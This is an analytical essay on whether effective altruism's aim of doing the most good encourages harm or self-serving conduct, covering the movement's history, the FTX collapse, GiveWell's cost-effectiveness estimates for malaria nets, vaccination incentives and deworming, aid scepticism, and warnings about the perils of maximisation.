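# Does effective altruism's aim of doing the most good lead to harmful or self-serving conduct?

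## What effective altruism set out to do and what it is accused of

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good, then give money or choose careers accordingly. It took shape between about 2007 and 2011, around Oxford University and an American charity evaluator called GiveWell. Its members fund malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, among other causes. Hardly anyone objects to helping people efficiently, but critics think the aim of doing the most good gives some members reasons to harm people and gives others a respectable cover for serving their own interests.

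### From the pond to the pledge

The argument that started the movement is much older than its name. In November 1971, nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer considered what people in rich countries owed them. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) based his answer on the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes.

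Most readers agree that they should rescue the child from the pond. Singer argues that the same principle applies much more widely. He thinks it makes no difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people could also help. One objection is that £5 from everyone would be enough, so nobody is obliged to give more than £5. Singer answers that this would follow if everyone gave £5, but they do not, so a person who gives more prevents more suffering. He concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty rather than an act of generosity, and that it is wrong to spend the money on new clothes to look well dressed.

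Singer's principle does not oblige anyone to steal in order to donate, because it releases people from the duty to help if helping would mean "doing something that is wrong in itself". Yet later in the essay he writes that preventing the starvation of millions abroad must be at least as pressing as upholding property norms at home. He was explaining why people condemn theft but excuse luxury, and did not recommend stealing, but a reader who wanted to justify it could start from that sentence.

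Eight friends who worked in finance spent their spare time trying to work out where to give. They asked private foundations to share what they had learned, but the foundations refused, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former co-workers and began working on the question full time.

In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had read Singer, decided to give away a large part of his income. That November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and the philosopher William MacAskill. Members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Within a year 64 people had joined, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*. By July 2015 membership had passed 1,000, according to Oxford University's *1000 people match Oxford philosopher's '10% of future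 income' charity pledge* (2015).

In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded a second group, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. The two Oxford groups wanted to hire staff, so they needed a shared legal body and a name for it. MacAskill recalled in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014) that choosing the name took "a painfully long amount of time". Until then people had used "super-hardcore do-gooder" as a makeshift label. The words considered for the new name included "utilitarian" and "consequentialist". In December 2011 the group voted for Centre for Effective Altruism, and the label came to be used for the people as well as the organisation.

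The movement found its largest funder in the same period. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna founded Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune during their lifetimes. According to its *About Us* page, Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell. It became a separate entity in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

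### What the definition includes

In *Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2017) defines the movement as a project whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to "benefit others as much as possible", and then act on the answer. They use trials and data where these exist, and careful argument where they do not. Benefiting others means improving their welfare, so a rare species or a fine landscape counts through the lives it makes better or worse. Everyone's welfare counts equally. MacAskill and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Altruism*, give an example in which Anya has 1 unit of well-being, Basilio 10 and Chloe 100. If Anya and Chloe changed places, the outcome would be exactly as good as before, and we can judge this without knowing anything else about the three.

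"As much as possible" means that an effective altruist looks for the option that does the most good with the money or time available, not just one that does some good. This requires some way of adding up benefits to different people, and the simplest way has awkward results. Suppose that sparing someone a mild headache is worth 0.01 units and preventing a death is worth 1,000. Curing 200,001 headaches would then do more good than saving two lives, by 2,000.01 units to 2,000. MacAskill and Pummer call this way of adding highly controversial and do not insist on it. Effective altruists agree that they should do the most good but disagree about how to measure it.

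Singer had written of duty, whereas MacAskill compares effective altruism to science, an activity nobody is obliged to take up. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted no requirement of sacrifice in the definition. In a 2017 survey of the wider membership, 56.5% of 1,843 people saw effective altruism more as a duty or obligation, and 37.7% saw it more as an opportunity. Many members therefore hold a more demanding view than the official wording, which matters when the accusation concerns what members do.

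Journalists often call the movement utilitarian. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on how good their outcomes are, and utilitarianism is the version that counts only well-being. On this view, an act is right only if no other available act would produce more well-being. A nurse who gives 10% of her pay to the charity she judges most effective, spends the rest on her children, and would never lie to raise funds is fully an effective altruist. But by the utilitarian standard, she acts wrongly whenever the rest of her pay could do more good elsewhere.

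A Christian or a Kantian could do as she does, which is why MacAskill thinks a wide variety of moral views should support the project. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who said the stakes are so high that rival theories "are all going to agree". Such agreement is plausible for malaria nets but much less so when the highest-scoring option involves deceiving someone, because the theories differ on such cases.

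The definition of effective altruism has changed in how it treats side constraints, the moral limits that hold even when breaking them would produce more good. In 2017 MacAskill wrote only that effective altruism does not include the claim that people may violate them, which is not the same as forbidding it. In 2020 MacAskill and Pummer considered the objection that always trying to do the most good may involve harming people, stealing, lying and neglecting one's family. They first replied that a person can pursue the project in only some parts of life, but admitted that a perfect effective altruist, who pursued it all the time, might still have to break the rules. So they added the words "without violating constraints" to the definition. The amendment shows what they endorse, but it is not evidence of how people behaved after absorbing the earlier, simpler version of the idea.

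### Earning to give

Some members applied the same calculation to their careers and chose earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. Suppose a graduate can earn $50,000 at a charity or $250,000 at a trading firm. If she takes the trading job and donates $150,000, then, ignoring taxes, she pays for three people to do the charity's work and still keeps twice the charity salary.

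The Daily Herald profiled an ordinary practitioner named Ottens, who looked for the most stressful job he could stand because stressful jobs usually paid more and he could then give more to reduce animal suffering. He and his wife own no fancy car and take no expensive holidays. The best-known practitioner was Sam Bankman-Fried. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), he had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX expressly to build wealth and give away 99% of it, and planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of that year. FTX collapsed a month after the article appeared, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

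MacAskill and Pummer write that many effective altruists treat donations as one of many factors in choosing a career. Even so, earning to give changes how people see a large income. Because the money is earned before it is given away, an onlooker cannot easily tell whether the earner is sincere until the donation is made.

### Three claims inside one charge

Critics tend to make several accusations at once. The philosopher Émile Torres, who used to reject such language, now calls the movement a dangerous cult that has caused a great deal of harm. The first harm listed in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) is that it produced Bankman-Fried. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026), the development economist Elizabeth Scharpf accuses Silicon Valley of using the movement to excuse reckless money-making. She also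 complains that effective altruists took credit for methods that economists such as Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer had pioneered. The dates support her on that point, but borrowing a method harms nobody. Her serious charge is laundering, and *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) also makes it, arguing that the movement gave a wealthy elite a justification for hoarding. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) is about where the movement's money goes.

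These accusations contain three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that effective altruism's ideas give sincere people reasons to do harm. A believer who counts only the total good can conclude that a theft which pays for enough malaria nets leaves the world better off. The best evidence would be records from the time, such as messages or sworn testimony, in which a believer weighs the harm against the good and goes ahead because the good seems greater. The claim would be weaker if the same person also cheated when no good cause would benefit, or if colleagues with the same beliefs refused to take part. Whether a careful reading of the ideas supports the harmful act is a separate question, because people can also act on a mistaken reading.

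Another claim is that the ideas give self-interested people an excuse. Timing and money are better evidence of this than professed belief. It matters whether the moral reason came before the choice, whether gifts have kept pace with promises, and whether the answer to "what does the most good?" keeps matching what already suited the person who asked. Critics cite Bankman-Fried in both arguments, but they should be careful, because his case supports the claim about sincere people only to the extent that he believed what he said, and the claim about excuses only to the extent that he did not.

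The claim about concentration is that a few donors supply most of the money, a small circle of people who trust one another decides who receives it, and too few outsiders can stop them. This could be true even if nobody had bad motives. There is evidence for the first part. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Roughly four-fifths therefore came from the fortune of the couple behind Good Ventures. That alone proves little, because any foundation built on a single fortune has the same feature. Stronger evidence would be grants between close associates that no outsider reviewed, or warnings that insiders heard and set aside.

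All three claims also need a comparison with similar groups, such as other cryptocurrency founders, other large donors and other tight-knit causes. A movement of tens of thousands of people will include some who lie and steal, so the question is whether it includes more of them than those groups do. It may also attract people who are already ambitious and comfortable with risk, in which case their conduct would be weaker evidence about the ideas than it seems.

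The harder comparison is with what the same people would otherwise have done. A trader who would have traded anyway, and given nothing, has done more good because of the movement. A student who would have become a doctor but went to work at FTX is a different case, because the movement changed the student's career. Ordinary giving offers a rough baseline. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) puts American donations at about $500 billion a year, or some 2% of national output. That share is not strictly comparable with a pledge of 10% of personal income, but the gap is wide. In *Some thoughts on charitable donations*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2025), a critic of great fortunes, calls consistent giving at that level truly admirable because most people do not do it. The movement should be blamed only for harm, and credited only for giving, that would not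 have happened without it.

### Size and standing in late 2026

The movement has no membership roll and no leader. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, refers to tens of thousands of people. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted about 58,000 people who engaged with its programmes in 2025, most of them lightly, and about 2,900 who attended its main conferences. Both figures rose by at least a quarter in a year, after two years of decline. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 68.8% of respondents were male, 75% were white and 70% leaned left. Their average age was 32.4.

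Funding has grown faster than membership. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion since it began and is on track to give $2 billion this year. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026). The two totals overlap, because the $1 billion commitment comes from Coefficient Giving. GiveWell's grants pay for things like malaria prevention and vaccination in poor countries, which does not fit Jacobin's complaint that effective altruists' circle of concern increasingly ends at one another. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health has for years received much more money than AI, according to *Under fire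 over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026).

Opinion of the movement is sharply split. Officials in the Trump administration have spent the autumn attacking it over AI. Singer replies that most people who know its tenets support it, citing a poll in The Economist, which has called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea". In France, Puel's *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (2026) introduces it as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. Some of those closest to the movement distance themselves from its name. Dario Amodei, an early figure in the movement who runs the AI company Anthropic, now disclaims any link. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the label carries "a lot of baggage", though he still shares the goal.

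Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In May Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would together create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would mean nearly $40 billion annually. Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for the money. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would arrive, since each Anthropic donor will decide individually.

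## How charities are compared and what this achieved in global health

GiveWell's researchers compare charities by estimating how many people an extra donation helps, how much better off they become and what would have happened without it. Many donors instead judge a charity by how little it spends on offices and staff. GiveWell's method works best in global health, because scientists have tested many programmes there in randomised trials, so effective altruism's defenders also have their best evidence in that field.

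### The guide dog and the eye operation

Toby Ord, the founder of Giving What We Can, argued for comparing charities in a 2013 essay, *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*. Training a guide dog and its owner in the United States cost about $40,000. Surgery for trachoma, an infection that turns the eyelashes inward until they scar the eye, cost less than $20 per patient in Africa. Ord concluded that the money spent on one guide dog would cure more than 2,000 people of blindness, so a donor who paid for the dog would give up almost all the good the money could do.

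The example spread through the movement, but its figures turned out to be unreliable. The operation turns the lashes outward again, which mainly prevents further damage and rarely restores lost sight. Some patients would never have gone blind without surgery, and in others the lashes turn inward again. Saulius Šimčikas, a researcher in the movement, described such problems on its online forum in 2017.

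Ord's point holds even with weaker numbers. Cataract surgery does restore sight, and if it cost $1,000 per person cured, the price of one guide dog would still cure 40 people. That is reason enough to prefer the surgery, but 40 is far fewer than 2,000, and striking estimates often shrink like this when someone checks them.

### From a bed net to a death averted

GiveWell's best-documented calculation concerns malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Insecticide-treated nets protect people from mosquitoes while they sleep. The Against Malaria Foundation buys the nets, and governments' malaria programmes hand them out. In December 2024 GiveWell recommended a $96 million grant for about 35 million nets in four countries. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* gives the following worked example for Nigeria, for each $1 million:

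| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Children under five who sleep under a net | $20.20 per child | about 49,500 |
| Leave out those who would have had a net anyway | 22% | about 38,500 |
| Multiply by the years a net protects | 1.2 years | about 46,000 child-years |
| Malaria deaths expected without nets | 0.68% a year | about 315 |
| Deaths that the nets prevent | 55% | about 170 |

Dividing $1 million by 170 gives about $5,900 for each young child's death averted.

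An insecticide-treated net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver, but protecting a young child costs about $20, because some nets go unused and most people who sleep under them are five or older. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives figures for Uganda, where a net costs $4.25. Families there use 63% of nets, an average of 1.8 people sleep under each net in use, and 17% of people are under five. Each net therefore protects 0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17 = 0.19 young children, and $4.25 divided by 0.19 is about $22 per child.

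GiveWell bases the 55% mainly on a 2018 review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical research. The review covered 23 randomised trials of nets and found that handing them out cut malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell assumes that deaths fall in a similar way. It estimates a 68% fall in malaria deaths for young children with full and effective protection, then allows for the insecticide resistance that has spread among mosquitoes since the trials.

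The death rate is the weakest input, because nobody reliably records why children die in the places with the most malaria. GiveWell starts from international estimates of malaria deaths. In its 2023 report, it also assumed that malaria indirectly caused another 0.75 deaths for each of these. Without that assumption, the estimated number of children saved would fall by more than 40%. GiveWell's staff think the true death rate in the Nigerian example probably lies between 0.34% and 1.02%. At the low end, the grant would miss the standard GiveWell then required of its top charities.

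That standard compares everything with giving cash to poor households. GiveWell's common unit is the value of doubling one person's spending for a year. On this scale, averting the death of a child under five is worth 116 units and averting an older person's death is worth 73. These moral weights are value judgements that no trial could confirm. Averting the 170 deaths is worth about 19,700 units, roughly six times what GiveWell expects from giving $1 million in cash.

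In the main model, half of the benefits come from saving young children's lives, 20% from saving older people's lives, and 30% from the extra income that children earn as adults because they escaped malaria. Counting all of this doubles the score to 12 times cash. GiveWell then adds 53% for smaller benefits minus downsides, takes off 4% for doubts about the charity, and takes off 15% because other funders might have paid. This gives 12 × 1.53 × 0.96 × 0.85, or about 15 times cash, compared with a bar of 8 at the time. Counting older people adds roughly 110 deaths averted to the 170. The two discounts reduce the total to about 230, which fits GiveWell's published figure of about $4,300 per life saved.

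The discount for other funders matters because a donation achieves little if someone else would have bought the same nets. The main other funders are the Global Fund, an international body that finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the US President's Malaria Initiative. GiveWell's staff ask these funders and national officials what they plan to do. In Nigeria, the staff concluded that the campaigns would have happened anyway but less often, and that the grant would cut the time between campaigns from 48–55 months to about 40. They have not yet checked systematically whether other funders stepped in where GiveWell declined to pay.

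In August 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the grant will pay for about 92 million nets but will increase the number people receive by only 46 million. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

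Before making the grant, GiveWell's researchers looked for signs that earlier campaigns had reduced child deaths. They used a household survey to compare children born just after a campaign in their province with children born just before it. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* reports that mortality was 16% lower among children born in the year after a campaign. This is close to the fall of at most about 14% that the model had implied, but the uncertainty range for the observed fall includes zero, so chance could explain it. The survey also showed that more than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign but only about half did two years later, so GiveWell is paying for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces.

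In GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025), which covers an earlier Congolese grant, researchers worried that campaigns were losing nets to corruption and poor infrastructure without recording the losses. Other researchers agree with GiveWell that nets are a good buy. *An investment case for the scaleup and use of insecticide-treated nets* (2023), which follows the guidelines of the Copenhagen Consensus, a think tank that ranks policies by costs and benefits, treats wider use of nets as the most effective malaria policy available.

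### What the totals count

GiveWell reports that donors have given over $2.6 billion to all the organisations and grants it has recommended. About $1.4 billion of that went to its four current Top Charities, which provide nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and payments for vaccination. The estimate of 340,000 lives saved covers only the $1.4 billion, which works out at about $4,100 per life.

GiveWell's figure for lives saved is a sum of forecasts. GiveWell (2021), on a page updated in January 2025, estimated that $1.15 billion given between 2009 and 2023 would save about 270,000 lives. GiveWell (2025) expected its 2024 grants to save another 74,000, for a total of about 344,000. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* adds 86,000 for the 2025 grants. GiveWell (2019), on a page updated in October 2026, puts the newest total at over 430,000 deaths averted by money directed through 2025. The same page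 says GiveWell had directed $3.5 billion by September 2026. Dividing that sum by the number of deaths averted would not give a valid cost per life saved, because the $3.5 billion includes 2026 grants and many programmes whose main purpose is not to prevent deaths.

The number of lives saved is an estimate, not a count. GiveWell makes each estimate when it approves a grant and does not usually revisit it. It has no estimates for individual grants made before 2020, so it assumes that those gifts did as much good per dollar as gifts in 2021. It considers this cautious, because cheap opportunities were probably easier to find in the early years. Even if the total were three times too high, the money would have prevented more than 110,000 deaths.

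Singer credits tens of thousands of effective altruists with the $1.4 billion and the 340,000 lives. That overstates the movement's role, because more than 160,000 people have given through GiveWell or on its advice, and many of them probably just wanted to find a good charity. Without GiveWell, most would presumably have given some of the money elsewhere. But few charities can show results this good, so most of the benefit would probably have been lost.

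### Paying parents to vaccinate

GiveWell has compared its forecast for one of its Top Charities, New Incentives, with what happened. New Incentives pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums when they bring infants for routine vaccinations. GiveWell thought the charity was promising but wanted better evidence, and Open Philanthropy funded a trial on GiveWell's advice. According to New Incentives, the trial ran from July 2017 to February 2020, and researchers randomly assigned 167 clinics to run the programme or serve as controls.

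IDinsight's *New evidence conditional cash transfers increase immunization coverage in North West Nigeria* reports that children in programme areas were 27 percentage points more likely to be fully immunised than children in control areas. Vaccination also rose by about 20 points in the control areas, where the government and others were working to improve it. A before-and-after comparison would have credited that rise to the programme. GiveWell does not expect every place to match the trial, and its *New Incentives (Conditional Cash Transfers to Increase Infant Vaccination)* assumes a gain of only 9 to 18 points.

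After the trial, GiveWell gave New Incentives about $17 million for 2021 to 2023 and predicted that this would prevent about 4,300 deaths. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) revised the figure to about 7,900, mainly because enrolling a child cost $18 instead of the expected $38. The cost fell partly because the charity had grown and partly because the Nigerian currency had lost value. Other changes lowered the estimate, including an increase from 67% to 76% in the share of enrolled children who GiveWell thinks would have been vaccinated anyway.

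GiveWell is unusually frank about mistakes in the review. Its staff made 21 forecasts about the grant and got 8 right. They published the review in July 2025, found several errors in it that month, and issued a corrected version. They also estimate that repeat enrolments, some of them fraudulent, rose from 5% in 2020 to 11% in 2023. However, the figure of 7,900 deaths still comes from a model, and GiveWell uses the original trial to estimate the effect on vaccination. The review confirms that the charity enrolled more children for less money, but not that more of them survived.

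Before the trial, IDinsight ran a small pilot study in three other Nigerian states to work out how much to pay. Nigeria's national ethics committee opened an inquiry into the timing of the pilot's ethical review and the omission of local authors from the resulting paper. IDinsight retracted the paper and changed its ethics policies. The main trial had the necessary approvals.

### The response to the 2025 aid cuts

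In early 2025 the US government froze foreign aid payments and cancelled many projects. GiveWell responded with 25 grants worth about $53 million, roughly 13% of what it granted that year. Childs (2026) followed one of these decisions in *How one organization is trying to close the funding gap*, a report for American public radio, which GiveWell helps to fund. A medical charity in northern Cameroon had cut back from 14 health centres to four centres and one hospital. GiveWell could not send independent researchers into a conflict zone, and the figures it had for child deaths seemed implausibly high. So a researcher spoke to the director of a hospital the charity supported, who said the charity's departure would be a catastrophe. GiveWell approved $1.9 million.

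Donors asked why GiveWell did not do much more. It raised $616 million in 2025, while the United States had been spending over $12 billion a year on global health. Teryn Mattox, GiveWell's research director, answered in a GiveWell podcast (2025) that the government had restored most of the money for life-saving programmes during the year. She also estimated that only 5% to 10% of the US budget could have met GiveWell's standard even if officials had spent it perfectly. They had not spent it perfectly, and Thailand, for example, received about 20 times as much American malaria money per young child's death as Nigeria.

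Here the aim of doing the most good led GiveWell to hold back, because its staff thought other uses of the money would save more people. Whether they were right depends on how well they could judge in such confusion. Mattox thought they had sometimes been too slow, and had spent longer than necessary in Cameroon trying to determine an exact death rate. She was prouder of grants worth a few hundred thousand dollars, which let charities plan malaria campaigns in six countries while waiting to learn whether the American money would arrive.

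### The argument over deworming

The case for deworming rests largely on one trial, whereas nets have been tested in 23. In 1998 the economists Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel began a study of 75 primary schools in western Kenya, where a charity gave children pills against intestinal worms. The schools started at different times, so those that started later served as a comparison group. In *Worms* (2004), Miguel and Kremer reported that the pills cut absence from school by a quarter. Untreated children also benefited, because fewer people around them were spreading worms. Test scores did not improve. Because the pills were so cheap, deworming looked extremely cost-effective, and GiveWell recommended deworming charities for about a decade.

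In 2015 epidemiologists led by Alexander Aiken and Calum Davey published a reanalysis of the original data. When they corrected errors in the computer code, the apparent benefit to more distant schools disappeared. They also thought the evidence on attendance was weaker than Miguel and Kremer had claimed. The two economists acknowledged a coding error but replied that the effects on attendance and on schools within three kilometres still held. Cochrane's reviewers pooled many trials and found that treating whole populations of children did little or nothing for their weight, haemoglobin or school results.

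The economists' best reply is that many children in such trials have few worms or none, so a small average gain can hide a real benefit to infected children. When Miguel, Kremer and colleagues traced the Kenyan pupils 20 years later, those who had received two to three extra years of treatment earned 13% more per hour. Sceptics doubt that a brief improvement in health, too small for most trials to detect, could raise earnings so much.

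GiveWell gave weight to both sides. It counted only 13% of the long-run income gain but still rated deworming above cash, because even a modest chance of a large benefit is worth paying for when the treatment is so cheap. In 2022 researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator that measures well-being, pointed out that the gains seemed to fade with time, which GiveWell had left out of its model. GiveWell accepted the point, and in the same year it removed deworming from its Top Charities, a list it now reserves for programmes it is confident about, though it could still fund deworming in other ways. Donors who had followed the earlier advice had funded a programme with much less certain benefits than donors who bought nets.

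### Whether aid does damage outside the sums

The economist Angus Deaton accepts that pills and nets can work but thinks that aid as a whole may do harm. In *The Great Escape* (2013) he argued that a government funded by foreign money can ignore its citizens, because it does not have to give them something in return for their taxes. If outsiders pay for the clinics, citizens lose one of their main reasons to hold their rulers to account, and in his view poor countries need accountable government more than anything donors can send. A trial could not detect this harm, because it would affect treated and untreated villages alike.

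Larry Temkin, a philosopher who had long supported aid, developed this worry in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022). Well-paid foreign charities can draw capable nurses and officials away from public service, and corrupt rulers can profit from the aid money. Temkin also saw a problem for Singer's pond analogy, because pulling a child out of a pond does not harm the local government, while gifts that each do good on their own might together leave a country worse off.

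MacAskill replied to both in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (2019). The strongest evidence against aid concerns large transfers meant to produce economic growth, and many sceptics agree that health programmes have saved lives. He added that if aid proved harmful, effective altruists would have reason to spend their money on something else, since they are committed to doing good and not to aid.

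The net campaigns support part of this reply. National malaria programmes run them, so the charity does not replace the state, and GiveWell's $427 million for 2025, spread over 32 countries, is small beside the budgets of the big official donors. But Deaton's worry partly applies even here. GiveWell admits that other funders may come to expect its money and adjust their own plans. In Chad the government promised to pay for nets in two areas, and the Against Malaria Foundation doubted that it would. GiveWell's calculation accounts for other donors who might have paid, but not for a government becoming less answerable to its people. Nobody knows how large that effect is. It would have to be very large to outweigh so many children's lives, though this is a judgement.

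Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford University, argued in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (Wired, 2024) that GiveWell gives donors a figure for lives saved but does not properly count the people its charities harm, or tell donors about them. For example, staff who carry cash may attract armed robbers, and families may use insecticide-treated bed nets for fishing. Wenar thinks donors who take credit for the benefits are also responsible for these harms.

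Defenders such as the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that every large health programme harms someone, as vaccination does, and that the harms Wenar described are tiny compared with the deaths averted. GiveWell includes downsides in its calculations, but in the Nigerian example it combines them with additional benefits in a single adjustment of plus 53%, so a reader of the summary cannot tell how large the harms are. Wenar is right that donors should be able to see them, even if this would seldom change where the money goes. The harms are also side effects, since the programmes do not save one child by injuring another, and families can turn down a net or a payment. The harms are therefore poor evidence that effective altruism leads people to harm some in order to help others.

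### Who deserves the credit

Most of the evidence GiveWell uses comes from people outside the movement. Scharpf points out that Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee helped set up a centre for randomised trials at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003, four years before GiveWell existed, and that they shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics with Kremer. Scharpf was among the students who studied how people in Ghana, Senegal and Kenya responded to net and deworming programmes.

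Economists' work shaped the programmes as well as the method. In a trial in Rajasthan, published in 2010, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues offered parents lentils and metal plates for having their children vaccinated. Full immunisation reached 39% in villages with regular vaccination camps and these gifts, compared with 18% in villages with camps alone and 6% in villages with neither. New Incentives' payments in Nigeria apply a similar idea. In Kenya, Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas found that charging pregnant women even 60 cents for a mosquito net cut uptake by 60 percentage points, a strong argument for giving nets away. Malaria researchers had done much of the testing of the nets before economists became involved.

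The economists had published their results, but most donors had not used them. GiveWell ranked the options, published its reasoning and persuaded people to donate. By May 2026 it had directed more than $600 million to net campaigns, according to GiveWell (2026). It also helped produce new evidence, because the New Incentives trial might not have taken place without its recommendation.

In late 2007, GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, promoted it on internet forums under false identities, asking where to find good advice about donating and then recommending GiveWell. Users of one forum, MetaFilter, exposed them around New Year 2008. The board investigated, fined each founder $5,000 and demoted Karnofsky. The founders deceived people for a cause they believed in, which is the kind of behaviour critics predict, but the board punished them within weeks.

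GiveWell's funding is less concentrated than the movement's as a whole. Individual donors and family foundations supplied 84% of what it raised in 2025, and Coefficient Giving supplied 16%. But in the largest single funding decision, Coefficient Giving paid $212 million of the $276 million for Congolese nets (Coefficient Giving 2026). A handful of people therefore had to agree before those nets could be bought, though outsiders can read and challenge the calculation.

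Self-interest explains little of this record, since donors in rich countries gain nothing from a bed net in Nigeria except satisfaction and perhaps a tax deduction. Singer, however, cites the 340,000 lives in an essay that is partly about the attacks on effective altruists over AI. The figure is good evidence against the view that the movement has achieved nothing, but the movement's other projects need evidence of their own.

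## Why maximising an uncertain good can go wrong

GiveWell can rank bed nets against cash because researchers have measured, at least roughly, what each does for people. Effective altruists who work on other problems usually have less evidence, and they do not all agree on what to measure. Maximising means choosing the option that scores highest on some measure. If the measure is faulty or the scores are rough guesses, that option can be a bad one, even when the person choosing it is honest and only wants to help.

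### Karnofsky's warning

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) that anyone who maximises one thing has to put everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless they are really sure they have picked the right thing. Effective altruists cannot be sure, because they cannot define or reliably measure the good they want to maximise, and they disagree about it among themselves. Karnofsky used to think that critics should target the community's behaviour and leave its central idea alone, because nobody could sensibly object to doing as much good as possible. He had changed his mind by September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed.

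Some effective altruists think that the more people who live in the far future, the better. Others, who care most about preventing suffering, think something close to the opposite. If both groups pursued their aims without restraint, they would become enemies within the same movement. Karnofsky also expected that someone who derived every action from a single goal would probably let friends down when helping them was inconvenient, and that some such people would persuade themselves that the goal justified lying.

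He thought that members mostly avoided these dangers, but he credited their good judgement rather than the ideas. In his experience, a typical member takes a job at an organisation with an unusual mission, gives an unusual amount to carefully chosen charities, perhaps stops eating meat, and otherwise lives much as before. He worried that this moderation might not survive as the movement grew, especially in circles where people showed off how extreme they were willing to be.

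Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that members of the movement face stronger pressure toward moderation than toward extremes. They want other people to like them, grew up with ordinary morality, want normal family lives, and worry about embarrassing the movement. Koehler saw fewer and weaker pressures toward extremes, such as the wish to seem hardcore and the movement's appeal to people who follow an argument wherever it leads.

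Koehler is probably right about the average member, but Karnofsky was worried about what a minority could do. The forces on Koehler's list are also weakest for people whose colleagues, friends and partners all belong to the movement. Another reply made this point about cities where many members live, because maximising wins approval there and dissent is hard, particularly for young people. Neither Karnofsky nor Koehler had data on how members behave. After FTX collapsed, Karnofsky wrote that he would now make the reassuring part of his essay less reassuring.

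Koehler also suggested that uncertainty might be a safeguard, because people who do not know exactly what the good is will hedge and avoid alienating anyone who might help them find out. That seems right, but it does not restrain members who feel sure they know what the good is.

### What the last one per cent costs

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord imagined a choice between saving one life, 99 lives and 100 lives. A strict maximiser thinks only saving 100 is right, and so would call saving 99 wrong, just like saving one. Ord thinks the difference that matters is between one and 99, and he wants effective altruists to aim for excellence rather than perfection.

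He also has a practical reason. People who set out to improve one thing start with the changes that achieve a lot and do little harm. Eventually, the only changes left add very little and do serious damage elsewhere. Someone who takes up running gets fitter and happier at first, but a runner who will give up anything for a faster time may sacrifice a career and several friendships to gain a few seconds.

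To illustrate how steep this can be, suppose there are two goods, and the best achievable combinations lie on the quarter circle x² + y² = 1, where x and y are the shares of each good's maximum. This example is invented and is not Ord's.

| Share of the first good's maximum | Share of the second good's maximum that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 14% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 90% | 44% |
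| 80% | 60% |

Giving up the last 1% of the first good keeps 14% of the second. Stopping at 99% therefore loses almost nothing if only the first good matters, and keeps a good deal of value if the second matters too. This result depends on the trade-off being curved, since along a straight line giving up 1% of one good would keep only 1% of the other. Ord's point that the improvements that sacrifice least get used up first is a reason to expect a curve, but he does not show that every real choice has one.

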